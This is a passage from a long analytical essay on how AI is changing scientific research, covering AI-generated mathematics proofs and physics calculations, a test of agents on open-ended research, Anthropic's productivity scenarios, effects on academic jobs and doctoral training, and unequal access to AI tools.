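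The next release did include that figure. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. According to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Those results therefore involved very little human direction.

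OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). The overall error rate is unknown, since hardly anyone had had time to read them. About 45% came with machine-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves about 400 for somebody to read. If each took a week, one specialist would need about eight years. Other AI systems can share the reading, but when Schwartz had three companies' models check his physics paper, all three missed the same terms in places.

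When a proof is written in Lean, experts have much less to check. They still have to read the formal statement of the theorem and confirm that it matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, but the software checks the proof.

The prompts were short, but mathematicians had already put a lot of judgement into the problems. Two of the August results settle three numbered problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians had spent decades deciding which questions were precise enough to answer and worth the effort. AI can now work through these problems much faster than people collected them. Once the good problems run short, either posing new ones will become more valuable or AI will pose them too.

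### Physics, with and without a guide

For most physics calculations there is no equivalent of Lean, so people check an answer by comparing it with their own. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Its initial score was lower because errors in the human solutions had caused several correct answers to be marked wrong.

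This is a problem for the view that the expert should be the final check. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, as it was here, human solutions are right 94% of the time (an invented figure), and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 problems, the AI would be right and the human wrong about 59 times, and the reverse would happen about 19 times. A physicist who trusted the human solution whenever the two differed would be wrong in about three-quarters of those cases. Comparing answers would still help by identifying the 78 or so problems that need a second look, as long as the reviewer didn't assume in advance that either answer was right.

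These were well-defined calculations that took a day at most. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a larger one in his former subfield. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) explains that he wanted a problem that physicists knew how to solve in principle but that seemed out of reach as a computation. The problem concerned scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to work out how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They calculate these as a series of ever finer corrections, counted in "loops", and each extra loop adds a great deal of work. About a month after the challenge, Claude reached nine loops in a simplified theory that physicists use as a testing ground. Von Hippel's contribution was knowing what would count as hard, because he had tried something similar himself.

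Schwartz has worked much more closely with Claude. In the paper he produced in December 2025, he had to find a wrong formula on which everything else rested. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how he then stopped fighting the model and let it look for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations turn up in very different sciences, and Claude found connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many were technically correct but unremarkable, so Schwartz brought in specialists from those fields, who steered the work towards questions their colleagues cared about.

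Over ten months, the problem experts had to correct in Schwartz's projects changed from wrong physics to correct results of little interest. The two projects are too different for a clean comparison, and Anthropic published both accounts. Still, this is what one would expect if AI's accuracy were improving faster than its ability to choose interesting problems.

Some of the direction people give AI is only a request for more. Anthropic also used a Claude model to look for weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Willison quotes a prompt telling the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The prompt begins with the word "again", so the model had evidently been told this before.

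### What people still contributed

In everyday use, people still supply most of the direction. Liao and colleagues found that academics exploring a new area often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, but once they were developing a specific question, the idea was usually their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar pattern in about 400,000 coding sessions, with people making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject. That fits the view that AI amplifies expertise, although experts may simply hand over bigger jobs.

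People also decide which results matter, even when the purpose is to measure AI. The research group Epoch AI keeps a collection of unsolved mathematical problems for tracking what AI can do, and sorts them into tiers by significance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, it relied on the opinions of mathematicians to choose the tiers, above all those on its editorial board. This doesn't show that a machine couldn't judge significance. A few thousand such rankings would be good training data for a model that predicts what mathematicians find interesting, and if its predictions were accurate, the board would need to judge fewer problems itself.

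Explaining and extending results is the third kind of work left to people. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI lists five later papers that build on the disproof. One shows that another well-known conjecture, about sums and products, is false for the real numbers, and another concerns how quickly a computer can find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. The model's result created more work for mathematicians, as we would expect if AI complements them. It is less clear how long this will last, because nothing prevents AI from writing the follow-up papers too, and OpenAI now publishes the model's own account of its thinking beside each solution, which does part of the explaining.

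I think explanation needs people by definition, because the point of mathematics is for people to understand it. But that need gives a more secure role to readers and teachers of mathematics than to those who are paid to prove new theorems.

### Why mathematics went first

OpenAI's model could fail on nine in ten of 4,000 problems and the project could still be a major success, because discarding a failed proof costs almost nothing. If each attempt had needed a $10,000 laboratory test, the 4,000 attempts would have cost $40 million, or about $108,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. At that price, it would be worth hiring someone who could tell in advance which 1,000 to test.

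Easy checks also help developers improve the models. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognise success. *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's study of AI use in research, reports that Anthropic treats a task's suitability for this kind of training as one factor separating what AI does well from what it does badly.

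TechSpot reports that researchers objected to OpenAI keeping its model closed. That affects who can use the model, but a mathematician can check the proof without knowing how the model found it. Readers of an experimental paper, however, need to know what the laboratory did and how many attempts it left out.

Results in other kinds of research are hard to check for different reasons, and those reasons affect how long experts will be needed. An experiment on a new drug has a right answer, but finding it takes years and a lot of money. Better robots or simulations could shorten the wait.

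Disputes over interpretation are harder for AI to settle. The 73 teams that analysed the same survey data on immigration reached very different estimates, and no experiment could settle which analysis was right. An AI might argue for one analysis better than any of the teams did, but it would still have to persuade people, and training a model to persuade does not necessarily train it to be right.

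Value judgements, such as how much risk of side effects is acceptable in exchange for a longer life, have no external check. People keep a role in these however capable AI becomes, because they have to live with the outcome. But this is little reason to need experts in particular, since a patient has at least as good a claim as a pharmacologist to decide what a longer life is worth.

### A test with open-ended questions

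An open problem in mathematics is usually a precise question that nobody has answered. With an open-ended question, part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. AI's successes in 2026 have mostly been on precise questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on open-ended ones in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning. One was how the personas that LLMs adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model's input data have drifted beyond what it can handle. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and access to the open web. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

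The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgement. They started with hypotheses close to those of the original researchers, then abandoned them after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. One grader, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after only a few had failed.

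AI reviewers had spotted many of the same faults. They never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review rounds, but they listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can already recognise bad research, developers might be able to use that ability to train it to do good research. They can't tell whether it has the ability, though, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

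The test covered only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when it was tested on one of the questions, but stronger models have come out since. It is also unclear how much of AI research is open-ended. If most progress comes from improving a measurable score, agents that are good at engineering may be enough.

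Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) build on this result in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to answer people who expect AI to take over research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and think most forecasts are based on the verifiable tasks.

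The evidence so far shows a chasm, but it is harder to show that the chasm is growing, because two rejected papers provide only one data point for open-ended work and no trend. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped run the experiment, so their essay interprets the results but adds no independent evidence. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models, which should settle the question better than argument can.

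They also claim that people and organisations change more slowly than AI improves. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether testing could be quicker, perhaps with more of it done by computer simulation. That would be a problem for the amplification view, because any reform that makes checking faster brings a field closer to the conditions in which AI has needed experts least.

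### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery*, published on 5 November, tries to estimate how much faster science could go if AI took over more of the work. Hermle, Jones, Althoff and their co-authors used automatic classifiers to sort 207,049 research sessions from August and September, surveyed 528 researchers and built an economic model.

Data analysis takes up 27.6% of research time but accounted for 33.7% of scientists' sessions in the ordinary Claude app and 48.1% in Claude Code, the coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Gathering data takes 28.6% of research time but accounted for only about 12% of sessions in each, since much of it is physical work. Scientists ranked coming up with ideas and hypotheses as most important to their results, yet it made up 4.2% of sessions in the app and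 2.1% in Claude Code.

That last figure may be weaker evidence than it looks that people keep the important judgements. Anthropic suggests that scientists may develop ideas during sessions that the classifier files under another task, that some prefer to do their own thinking, and that some find current AI poor at it. Only the last of these explanations concerns what AI can do. 박 reports that the classifier also made mistakes, identifying the field correctly in 83% of 5,000 artificial test transcripts and the exact task in 69%, though the broad patterns held up when Anthropic kept only the sessions classified with confidence.

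The economic model then asks how much more research the same budget would produce. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news summary, gives these multiples of present output:

| Field | Present AI abilities, widely adopted | All non-physical steps automated |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 | 15 to 16 |
| Computer science | 1.96 | 15 to 16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 3 to 4 |

Anthropic presents these as scenarios, and nobody has observed gains of this size. The first column assumes that scientists everywhere use AI for whatever it can do. AI would then take over between 27% and 52% of the hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, according to the Chinese report *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (新智元, 2026). By the bottleneck formula, removing 38% of the hours lets the same people do about 1.6 times as much research, since 1/0.62 ≈ 1.6. That is well above the gain of about 1.2 times that the survey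 behind Google's study implies for scientists today.

The estimate of what AI can do comes from a language model's ratings of the tasks, not from timing scientists at work. The analysis also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials and does not fully account for the quality of the hypotheses. If AI helps people test twice as many ideas but the extra ones are worse, useful output will less than double.

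Researchers in laboratory fields such as chemistry spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If that work stayed the same and everything else became instant, the formula would cap the gain at a factor of 2.5, yet the scenario gives three to four. The model must therefore allow some adjustment that the formula rules out. Presumably researchers do more of the steps that AI has sped up, such as analysing each experiment more thoroughly, and get more out of the same bench time.

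The second column is more relevant to whether experts will still be needed, but it can't settle the matter. It is based on the assumption that AI carries out every non-physical step, including choosing the question and judging the result, and whether AI will be able to do that is the point in dispute. The column shows what would follow if experts' judgement stopped being scarce, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

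Roughly 40% of the 528 researchers surveyed expected AI to carry out entire research projects independently by 2030, about 64% expected it by 2035, and 16% thought it would never happen. Most of them were active AI users in the life and health sciences, so these forecasts mainly reflect people who already like the tools. In Claude Science, Anthropic's bundle for researchers, 73.3% of biology and biomedicine sessions showed a high degree of autonomy, compared with 23.7% in the ordinary app. Those sessions were single tasks, however, and a tool that runs a long analysis unaided may still need someone to decide whether the analysis is worth running.

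### Signs that expert judgement is losing its value

The clearest sign that experts are no longer needed would be that adding one to the AI stops improving the result, as happened when people partnered with machines in chess. Researchers could test for this by running the same projects with AI alone and with AI steered by a specialist, then having other specialists grade the results without knowing which was which. A specialist would still have made a large difference in Schwartz's projects, and probably in the two rejected papers. For the 50 physics calculations, it is hard to see what a specialist could have added beyond posing the questions.

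A second sign would be agents passing the test that Kirgis and colleagues set, ideally with blind graders and with good human papers mixed in. Passing would be stronger evidence if the agents also chose the question. Mathematicians could test this ability by rating a mix of new problems posed by AI and by people, then tracking which ones their colleagues took up over the following years. If AI's problems did as well as people's, supporters of the amplification view could no longer argue that experts are needed to pose questions.

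Laboratories could also measure how much a specialist's judgement still adds by recording how often the specialist is right when they disagree with an AI and someone later works out the correct answer. This would take little extra effort during ordinary work. On well-defined physics problems, the AI may already be right more often.

Some signs that experts are needed less are easy to misread. Scientists in OpenAI's study followed up on about a third of their requests. If that share fell, the output might need less correction or people might have stopped paying attention, and only the later error rate would show which. A fall in the number of academic posts would be just as ambiguous, because universities also cut jobs when money is short.

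Many of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. If backlogs keep growing, a person who can pick the right ten hypotheses out of a thousand could instead become more valuable, at least until a machine picks them better. A machine has already done so in one small case, Peltz's liver experiment, where the AI's drug candidates beat his own.

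## What happens to academic jobs and training?

Most of today's experts learned their field as research assistants, doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate), and much of their work then consisted of routine tasks that AI can now do. People who worry about this tend to treat three separate claims as one: that AI removes junior research work, that it removes academic posts, and that it stops novices from becoming experts.

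Academic job losses and poorer training could occur separately. A laboratory might keep all its assistants but have them do nothing except approve AI output, so that they learn little. A university might close posts because it has run out of money but train its remaining students as well as before. Evidence suggests that AI may be reducing entry-level employment in some occupations, and that novices understand less of the work they hand over to it, but there is hardly any evidence yet that academics have lost posts because of AI.

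### Junior research work

The most quoted figure comes from the wider labour market. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 16% in relative terms, after allowing for shocks that hit particular firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Most of the decline came in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them.

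A relative fall measures the change in one group against the change in another. If jobs for young workers in exposed occupations fell by 12% while jobs in the comparison group grew by 5%, the relative fall would be 16% (0.88/1.05 ≈ 0.84), although only 12% of the jobs had gone.

In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the 16% gap to 19% in *No Widespread Displacement*. As the title suggests, they do not think AI is putting large numbers of people out of work, and they call their findings early, descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates. A review from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites other studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

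Other economists have looked for the same effect and not found it. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports little sign that AI has reduced job advertisements. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, found no drop in advertisements at firms or in industries that adopted more AI, but they counted all vacancies together and could have missed a fall in particular occupations. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees.

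These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a hotel job instead lowers employment in an exposed occupation but does not count as unemployed.

A weak economy is the main rival explanation. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) reports that summer hiring of teenagers slowed even in sectors that AI barely affects. Firms that want to shrink often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, so a slowdown would hurt young workers first. But a slowdown doesn't easily explain why they would be hurt more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, especially since the payroll result holds when technology firms are excluded.

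None of these studies looks at research jobs separately. The best evidence on research jobs comes from economics, where authors usually thank their research assistants by name. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, collected 56,585 working papers from 24 series. In the series that institutions publish, the share of papers crediting any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six.

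Fourie then compared papers by the same economist. Papers that disclosed AI use credited about 0.55 more named assistants than the others, which averaged 0.83. The difference appeared only in papers that used AI for research work such as coding or data analysis, and not in those that used it only for writing.

AI can increase the demand for research assistants even when it makes their work faster, because researchers may respond by doing more of it. Suppose a study needs ten analyses and each takes an assistant ten hours, for a total of 100 hours. If AI cuts each analysis to four hours, a professor who still wants ten needs only 40 hours of help, but one who decides to run 30 needs 120. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the market for research assistants and finds that AI is more likely to increase hiring by professors who care about the quality of their papers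 than by those who care about the number.

Fourie's result is weaker than it first looks. An economist may use both AI and extra assistants on the most ambitious projects, in which case neither causes the other. Most of the variation in disclosure comes from the equivalent of about three paper series. Acknowledgements also don't record hours or pay. An assistant who works on one paper one year and three the next will appear in three times as many acknowledgements, even if no one hires a second assistant. Fourie's own paper thanks no research assistant. Google's Gemini drafted the text, and other models edited it and helped with the code.

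The number of doctoral and postdoctoral places is falling, but mostly for reasons other than AI. Doctoral admissions at major US research universities fell by 15% for autumn 2026, mainly because of cuts in federal research funding, and nobody seems to have examined whether AI contributed. In *The Economics of Postdoctoral Researcher Positions*, Ginther and Rosenbloom (2026) suggest that the United States may have reached "peak postdoc", and mention tighter immigration rules and rising pay.

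Some of this decline happened before ChatGPT. According to an essay on the Japanese life-science site BioMedサーカス.com, Japan had 15,590 postdocs in the 2018 financial year and 13,657 in 2021. In the United States, the number of postdocs in biology and biomedicine fell by 9% between 2018 and 2022, when new life-science PhDs could expect about $110,000 a year in industry and $54,000 as postdocs.

### Academic posts

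In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) asked an audience of economists in November whether AI will replace professors as well as research assistants, though he calls himself an optimist. Al-Hashimi and Jennings describe widespread job losses across the university sector, but it is unclear how much AI has to do with these losses.

Economics again has the best figures. Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025) quotes the economist John List, who reported that US advertisements for full-time academic posts had fallen by 33% in a year. Federal hiring of economists had fallen by 71%, which List blamed on spending cuts and a government shutdown. The American Economic Association (2025) surveyed the heads of 239 American economics departments, and 29.7% said they were under a hiring freeze. Just over half of those freezes had begun in 2025.

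The decline started before the cuts, however. Advertisements dipped suddenly in 2023, and in 2024 they were 16% below their 2015 to 2019 average, according to Marginal Revolution's *The evolution of the economics job market* (2025). The article's explanation is that the market never made up for the hiring it lost in the pandemic. AI probably wasn't the cause, even though the dip followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because the ChatGPT of 2023 could not do an assistant professor's research, let alone the teaching.

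AI has little direct influence on how many posts exist, because budgets set the number. According to the essay on BioMedサーカス.com, a university does not advertise another assistant professorship just because a postdoc works twice as fast. Where tuition fees pay for lecturers, falling student numbers reduce the number of posts whatever AI can do, just as funding cuts do.

AI could still affect which posts universities cut, or whether they restore them when money returns. Comparing fields within the same university could test this, since they share a budget. If AI were reducing posts, statistics and computer science should lose more of them than field biology, after allowing for changes in student numbers. So far, the large recent falls in hiring have obvious financial causes and would probably have happened without AI.

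### What novices learn when an agent does the work

The clearest evidence on learning comes from *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 59 computer science students at two American colleges, from undergraduates to doctoral students. The analysis covers the 54 who passed their attention checks. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board.

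The researchers randomly gave each student either an AI coding agent or a chatbot. The agent edited the student's files directly. The chatbot could not see the files and gave only short, generic snippets, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers did not tell either group that a test would follow.

The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it. Some were about which functions it contained, and others were about what would happen if a certain line changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add features to their website, such as a reset button, and this time everyone had only the chatbot.

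Students with the agent finished the website faster and more accurately, but scored much lower on questions about how it worked. With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood less of it, so grading only the websites would not have revealed the difference.

The evidence that the agent made code harder to extend is less direct and less reliable than the result on understanding. The two groups scored about the same on the extra features, but the agent users had started from better websites. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. However, a student who built an equally good website without the agent was probably a stronger programmer, perhaps in ways the researchers' short background quiz did not measure.

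How students used the agent may also matter. The seven who accepted its changes file by file scored 78% on the questions, while the six who let changes through by sending another request scored 62%. But the first group also knew more to begin with, and still scored below the chatbot group's average.

The experiment measured whether people understood code they had just produced, not whether they became better programmers. It lasted about two hours and used GPT-4.1, an old model. A student who understands less of every project for five years would probably learn less overall, but nobody has followed students for that long.

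A study of doctoral dissertations covers a longer period but shows less about causes. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, ran an AI detector on the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI writing before 2023, but 29% of the 2026 dissertations contained some. AI writing was more common among students from countries where English is not the main language and in lower-ranked programmes.

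Within the same programme and year, graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Gross and colleagues treat careers as a possible sign of how well students had trained. But a student who has already decided to leave for a better-paid job has less reason to work hard on a dissertation. This explanation fits the finding that the pattern was strongest among students from the United States, who are less likely to use AI simply because they struggle with English.

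### Why laboratories might stop training

If beginners learn by doing junior work, automating that work creates a problem that no single laboratory has reason to solve:

1. People become experts largely by doing junior work under supervision.
2. Laboratories take on beginners partly because that work is useful to them.
3. AI can do much of the work for less money.
4. Trained experts usually leave, so most of the benefit of training them goes to other laboratories.
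5. Each laboratory therefore saves by automating, and none has a financial reason to train the next generation.

Fourie summarises an economic model by Garicano and Rayo in which training survives only while a junior's work is worth at least as much as it costs the senior to supervise and teach them. The table gives a made-up example for one trainee over one year, with the stipend included.

| | Before AI | With AI |
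|---|---|---|
| Value of routine work | $50,000 | $5,000 (the price of having AI do it) |
| Value of other work | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Stipend | −$45,000 | −$45,000 |
| Supervisor's time | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Gain or loss to the laboratory | +$5,000 | −$40,000 |

The laboratory would bear the whole loss, even though the trainee is as able as before and may be worth far more than $40,000 to science over a career. In principle trainees could pay for their own training by accepting less money, but here the stipend would have to fall to $5,000.

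*Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) argues that astrophysicists, who have relied on students and postdocs for routine tasks, have no incentive to spend time on novices once AI can produce routine papers.

The argument also depends on the premise that people become experts by doing junior work. Ergosphere's essay *The machines are fine* imagines two students, Alice and Bob, who each finish a first project after a year. Alice did the work herself and can now sense when something is wrong with a plot. Bob used an agent, and without it he would be no more capable than when he started. A supervisor who judged them by their papers would see no difference.

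In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Zhang (2026) argues that checking a result takes the same expertise as producing it, so people who have never done a task cannot tell whether AI has done it correctly. He gives the example of difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over time. It assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel if nobody had intervened. To see when that assumption fails, a student needs to have worked through a case by hand, not just run the software. If he is right, a generation of researchers that skips junior work will be unable to supervise the AI that does it.

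Zhang's claim is probably too strong as a general rule. In *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a Data & Society panel discussion, Nicole Nelson of the University of Wisconsin–Madison describes how checking the work changes when robots take over pipetting, the transfer of small amounts of liquid. A person at the bench can hear an air bubble in the pipette. Someone supervising a robot looks for an odd shape in a pressure graph, which is an easier skill to acquire and one that many people could learn without ever having pipetted.

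The two examples may differ because an instrument can detect a bubble, while a false assumption about parallel trends may leave no detectable sign. The training problem is therefore most serious where errors are hard to see, which is also where experts seem to keep their advantage over novices. The problem would matter much less if AI no longer needed experts to oversee it.

### Replies to the training argument

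One reply is that young scientists who use AI do better. In Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million papers, AI users became project leaders 1.37 years earlier than others. But a selection effect may explain much of that gap, and AI teams also had fewer junior members. Beginners who find a place could therefore advance faster even as fewer of them find one.

Another reply is that scientists put most of the time they save back into research, as respondents to Codreanu and colleagues' survey said they did. A supervisor who gains seven hours a week could spend some of them teaching. But the training argument is about what supervisors have reason to do, and the average time put back into research doesn't show whether any of it went to students.

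Perhaps the strongest reply is that cheaper research raises the demand for researchers. Fourie's comparison of papers by the same economist is consistent with this: AI use seems to go with larger studies and more assistants. Fourie also cites work by Jiang and Wang, who found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with and without research assistants. Economists who could never afford an assistant would not have trained one, so their use of AI does not take a job from a beginner.

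How far demand can grow depends on who pays. A company that makes research cheaper may sell more of it, but a university laboratory usually has a fixed grant. Suppose a laboratory has $300,000 a year for staff and employs three juniors at $100,000 each. If it spends $20,000 of that on AI, it can still afford 2.8 juniors and will get more done. The jobs are at risk only if the head of the laboratory would rather spend the next $100,000 on computing or materials than on a person. BioMedサーカス.com's essay discusses whether a professor will keep the same number of postdocs when AI does the analysis, or employ fewer and buy more reagents.

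Some people also think junior work was never very good training. pracheeac, in *Free the PhD*, argues that doctoral students spend so much time on routine tasks that they rarely practise choosing which question to study, and that almost everyone passes the examinations meant to test this skill. If AI did the routine work, students could make that choice many times instead of once or twice. That would be a good use of the time saved, provided students still learn enough to tell promising questions from those that only sound promising. Al-Hashimi and Jennings argue that this takes expertise in the field, because LLMs quickly suggest credible-sounding questions but struggle to establish whether those questions are still open or worth studying.

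### Remedies, and which ones people have tried

Zhang proposes that supervisors identify the tasks that mainly serve as training and keep AI out of them, and that researchers occasionally do some delegated tasks by hand, for example by writing their own first draft before reading the AI's. A similar proposal is for students to use AI for a task only after they can finish it unaided, explain it and catch their own mistakes. There seem to be no published trials of either proposal in doctoral training, and both depend on supervisors who are willing to let work take longer.

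The experiment by Balepur and colleagues can be read as a small test of a different remedy, limiting what the tool will do. Students whose chatbot would not write their code understood the code better, but they built worse websites and took longer. Students also tended to prefer the agent that wrote code for them, so a voluntary limit might not last. Balepur and colleagues suggest gentler limits that they have not tested, such as an agent that asks students to rewrite lazy requests in technical terms, or one that writes simpler code.

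In *Don't let your students use AI as a ghostwriter*, published in Nature, a supervisor describes six months in which students argued with AI agents. The supervisor says the method led to several new findings that AI could not have reached alone. This is encouraging, but it is one group's report on itself, without a comparison group, and the findings don't measure what the students learned.

Universities could also change what they require for a doctorate, but few have done much so far. Gross and colleagues found that few of 146 leading American research universities had AI policies that explicitly covered dissertations, and fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use. With a disclosure rule, examiners would know where to probe, but not what a student understands. They could test that by asking candidates about their own work, as Balepur and colleagues asked students about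 their own code. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* raises the more radical possibility of earning the doctorate while already employed as an astrophysicist. Employers would then have a reason to train doctoral candidates, but they would first have to hire people without doctorates.

Most of these remedies don't change the laboratory's incentive, but funding tied to trainees would. In the made-up example, training one person costs the laboratory $40,000 a year once AI can do the routine work. If a fellowship paid the $45,000 stipend, the laboratory would gain $5,000, as it did before AI. Fellowships that go directly to students have existed for decades, so funders could expand an existing system instead of creating one. But these fellowships pay for a student's presence in the laboratory, not for teaching, and a supervisor could accept the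 money and still give the interesting work to an agent. Funders could make later awards depend on what former trainees can do, though they would have to wait years to find out.

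## Who can get the strongest research tools, and how access could be widened

Students learn to work with the tools their laboratory has, and laboratories differ greatly in what they can get. Supporters of the concentration view think those differences matter more than skill. Price is the obvious barrier, but a researcher may also lack computing power, data or technical training, live in a country the provider does not serve, or need a model that its developer has not released to anyone.

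### How far scientists trail the newest models

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*, measured the gap by model size, meaning the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training). They listed 1,942 foundation models (large pre-trained models that other people can adapt to many tasks) and found 268,694 papers that cited at least one. A classifier then separated the papers that used or adapted a model from those that only mentioned it.

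In 2019, the median model built by developers was 1.8 times as large as the median model adopted by scientists, and by 2024 it was 26 times as large. Scientists moved to bigger models over those years, but developers' models grew faster. Nearly half of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 100 million parameters, while nearly three-quarters of new models had at least a billion.

The figure of 26 depends on the method. A revised version of the study compares means instead of medians. By that measure, the models scientists used in 2015 were 5.4 times as large as those developers were building, and by 2024 new models were 6.9 times as large as the ones scientists used. Both versions show science falling behind, but at quite different speeds.

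Part of the gap probably reflects what scientists need rather than what they can access. Vision models, which analyse images, made up 65% of scientists' adoptions, whereas 52% of the models developers built were language models, which tend to be much larger. A biologist who counts cells in microscope images doesn't need a model with a hundred billion parameters. Bigger models also don't always do better within a field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of MSAPairformer, a protein model with only 111 million parameters that outperformed earlier leading methods.

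The study also misses most everyday use, because it counts a model only if a paper describes using it, and its data end in 2024. It leaves out, for example, a scientist who asks a chatbot for a plotting script and never mentions it. The 26-fold gap therefore fairly measures how outdated the models in published methods are, but it is a poor guide to how many scientists lack a good assistant.

It is also unclear how much the lag hurts them. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using a model ten times as large had 1.3 times as many citations and appeared in journals whose impact factor, a measure of average citations, was 2.3 points higher. But this may be because rich groups can afford both large models and the kind of work that good journals publish. Papers using larger models also had longer author lists, which fits this explanation.

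### What a project costs

For some kinds of research, the AI is already cheap. Zhang, the sociologist who worries about students skipping junior work, built a set of 26 add-on skills for Claude Code that takes a social scientist from a rough idea to a manuscript ready for submission. He estimates that a full run costs $5 to $15 in tokens. The system can fetch public data or analyse data the researcher supplies, but it cannot collect new data, so anyone who needs a new survey will spend far more on the survey than on the AI.

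Other projects cost much more. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended questions each had a $3,000 budget for model use. Anthropic's search for weaknesses in cryptography cost $100,000, enough to pay for between 6,700 and 20,000 runs of Zhang's system.

Zhang still counts cost as a barrier, and gives the price of Claude Pro, an ordinary paid subscription, as $20 a month. That is 0.2% of income for a professor who earns $10,000 a month and 4% for a lecturer who earns $500 (both salaries are invented but realistic). A $200 monthly subscription would take 2% of the professor's income and 40% of the lecturer's. The lecturer could probably afford the cheaper plan, but certainly not the other.

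Falling prices help less than one might expect, because researchers use more AI as it gets cheaper and more capable. If the price of a token falls by 80% and an agent uses ten times as many tokens as a chatbot did, the bill doubles. A lecturer with a small budget can then afford to use a chatbot, while richer colleagues have moved on to agents.

### Barriers that money does not remove

Zhang names three barriers to using his system besides cost. It requires a command line and some programming experience. Like most AI systems, it works best in English, and he tuned it to leading English-language journals. It covers 22 journals, mostly in quantitative social science, so qualitative researchers and regional specialists get less from it and sometimes get advice that is wrong for their field.

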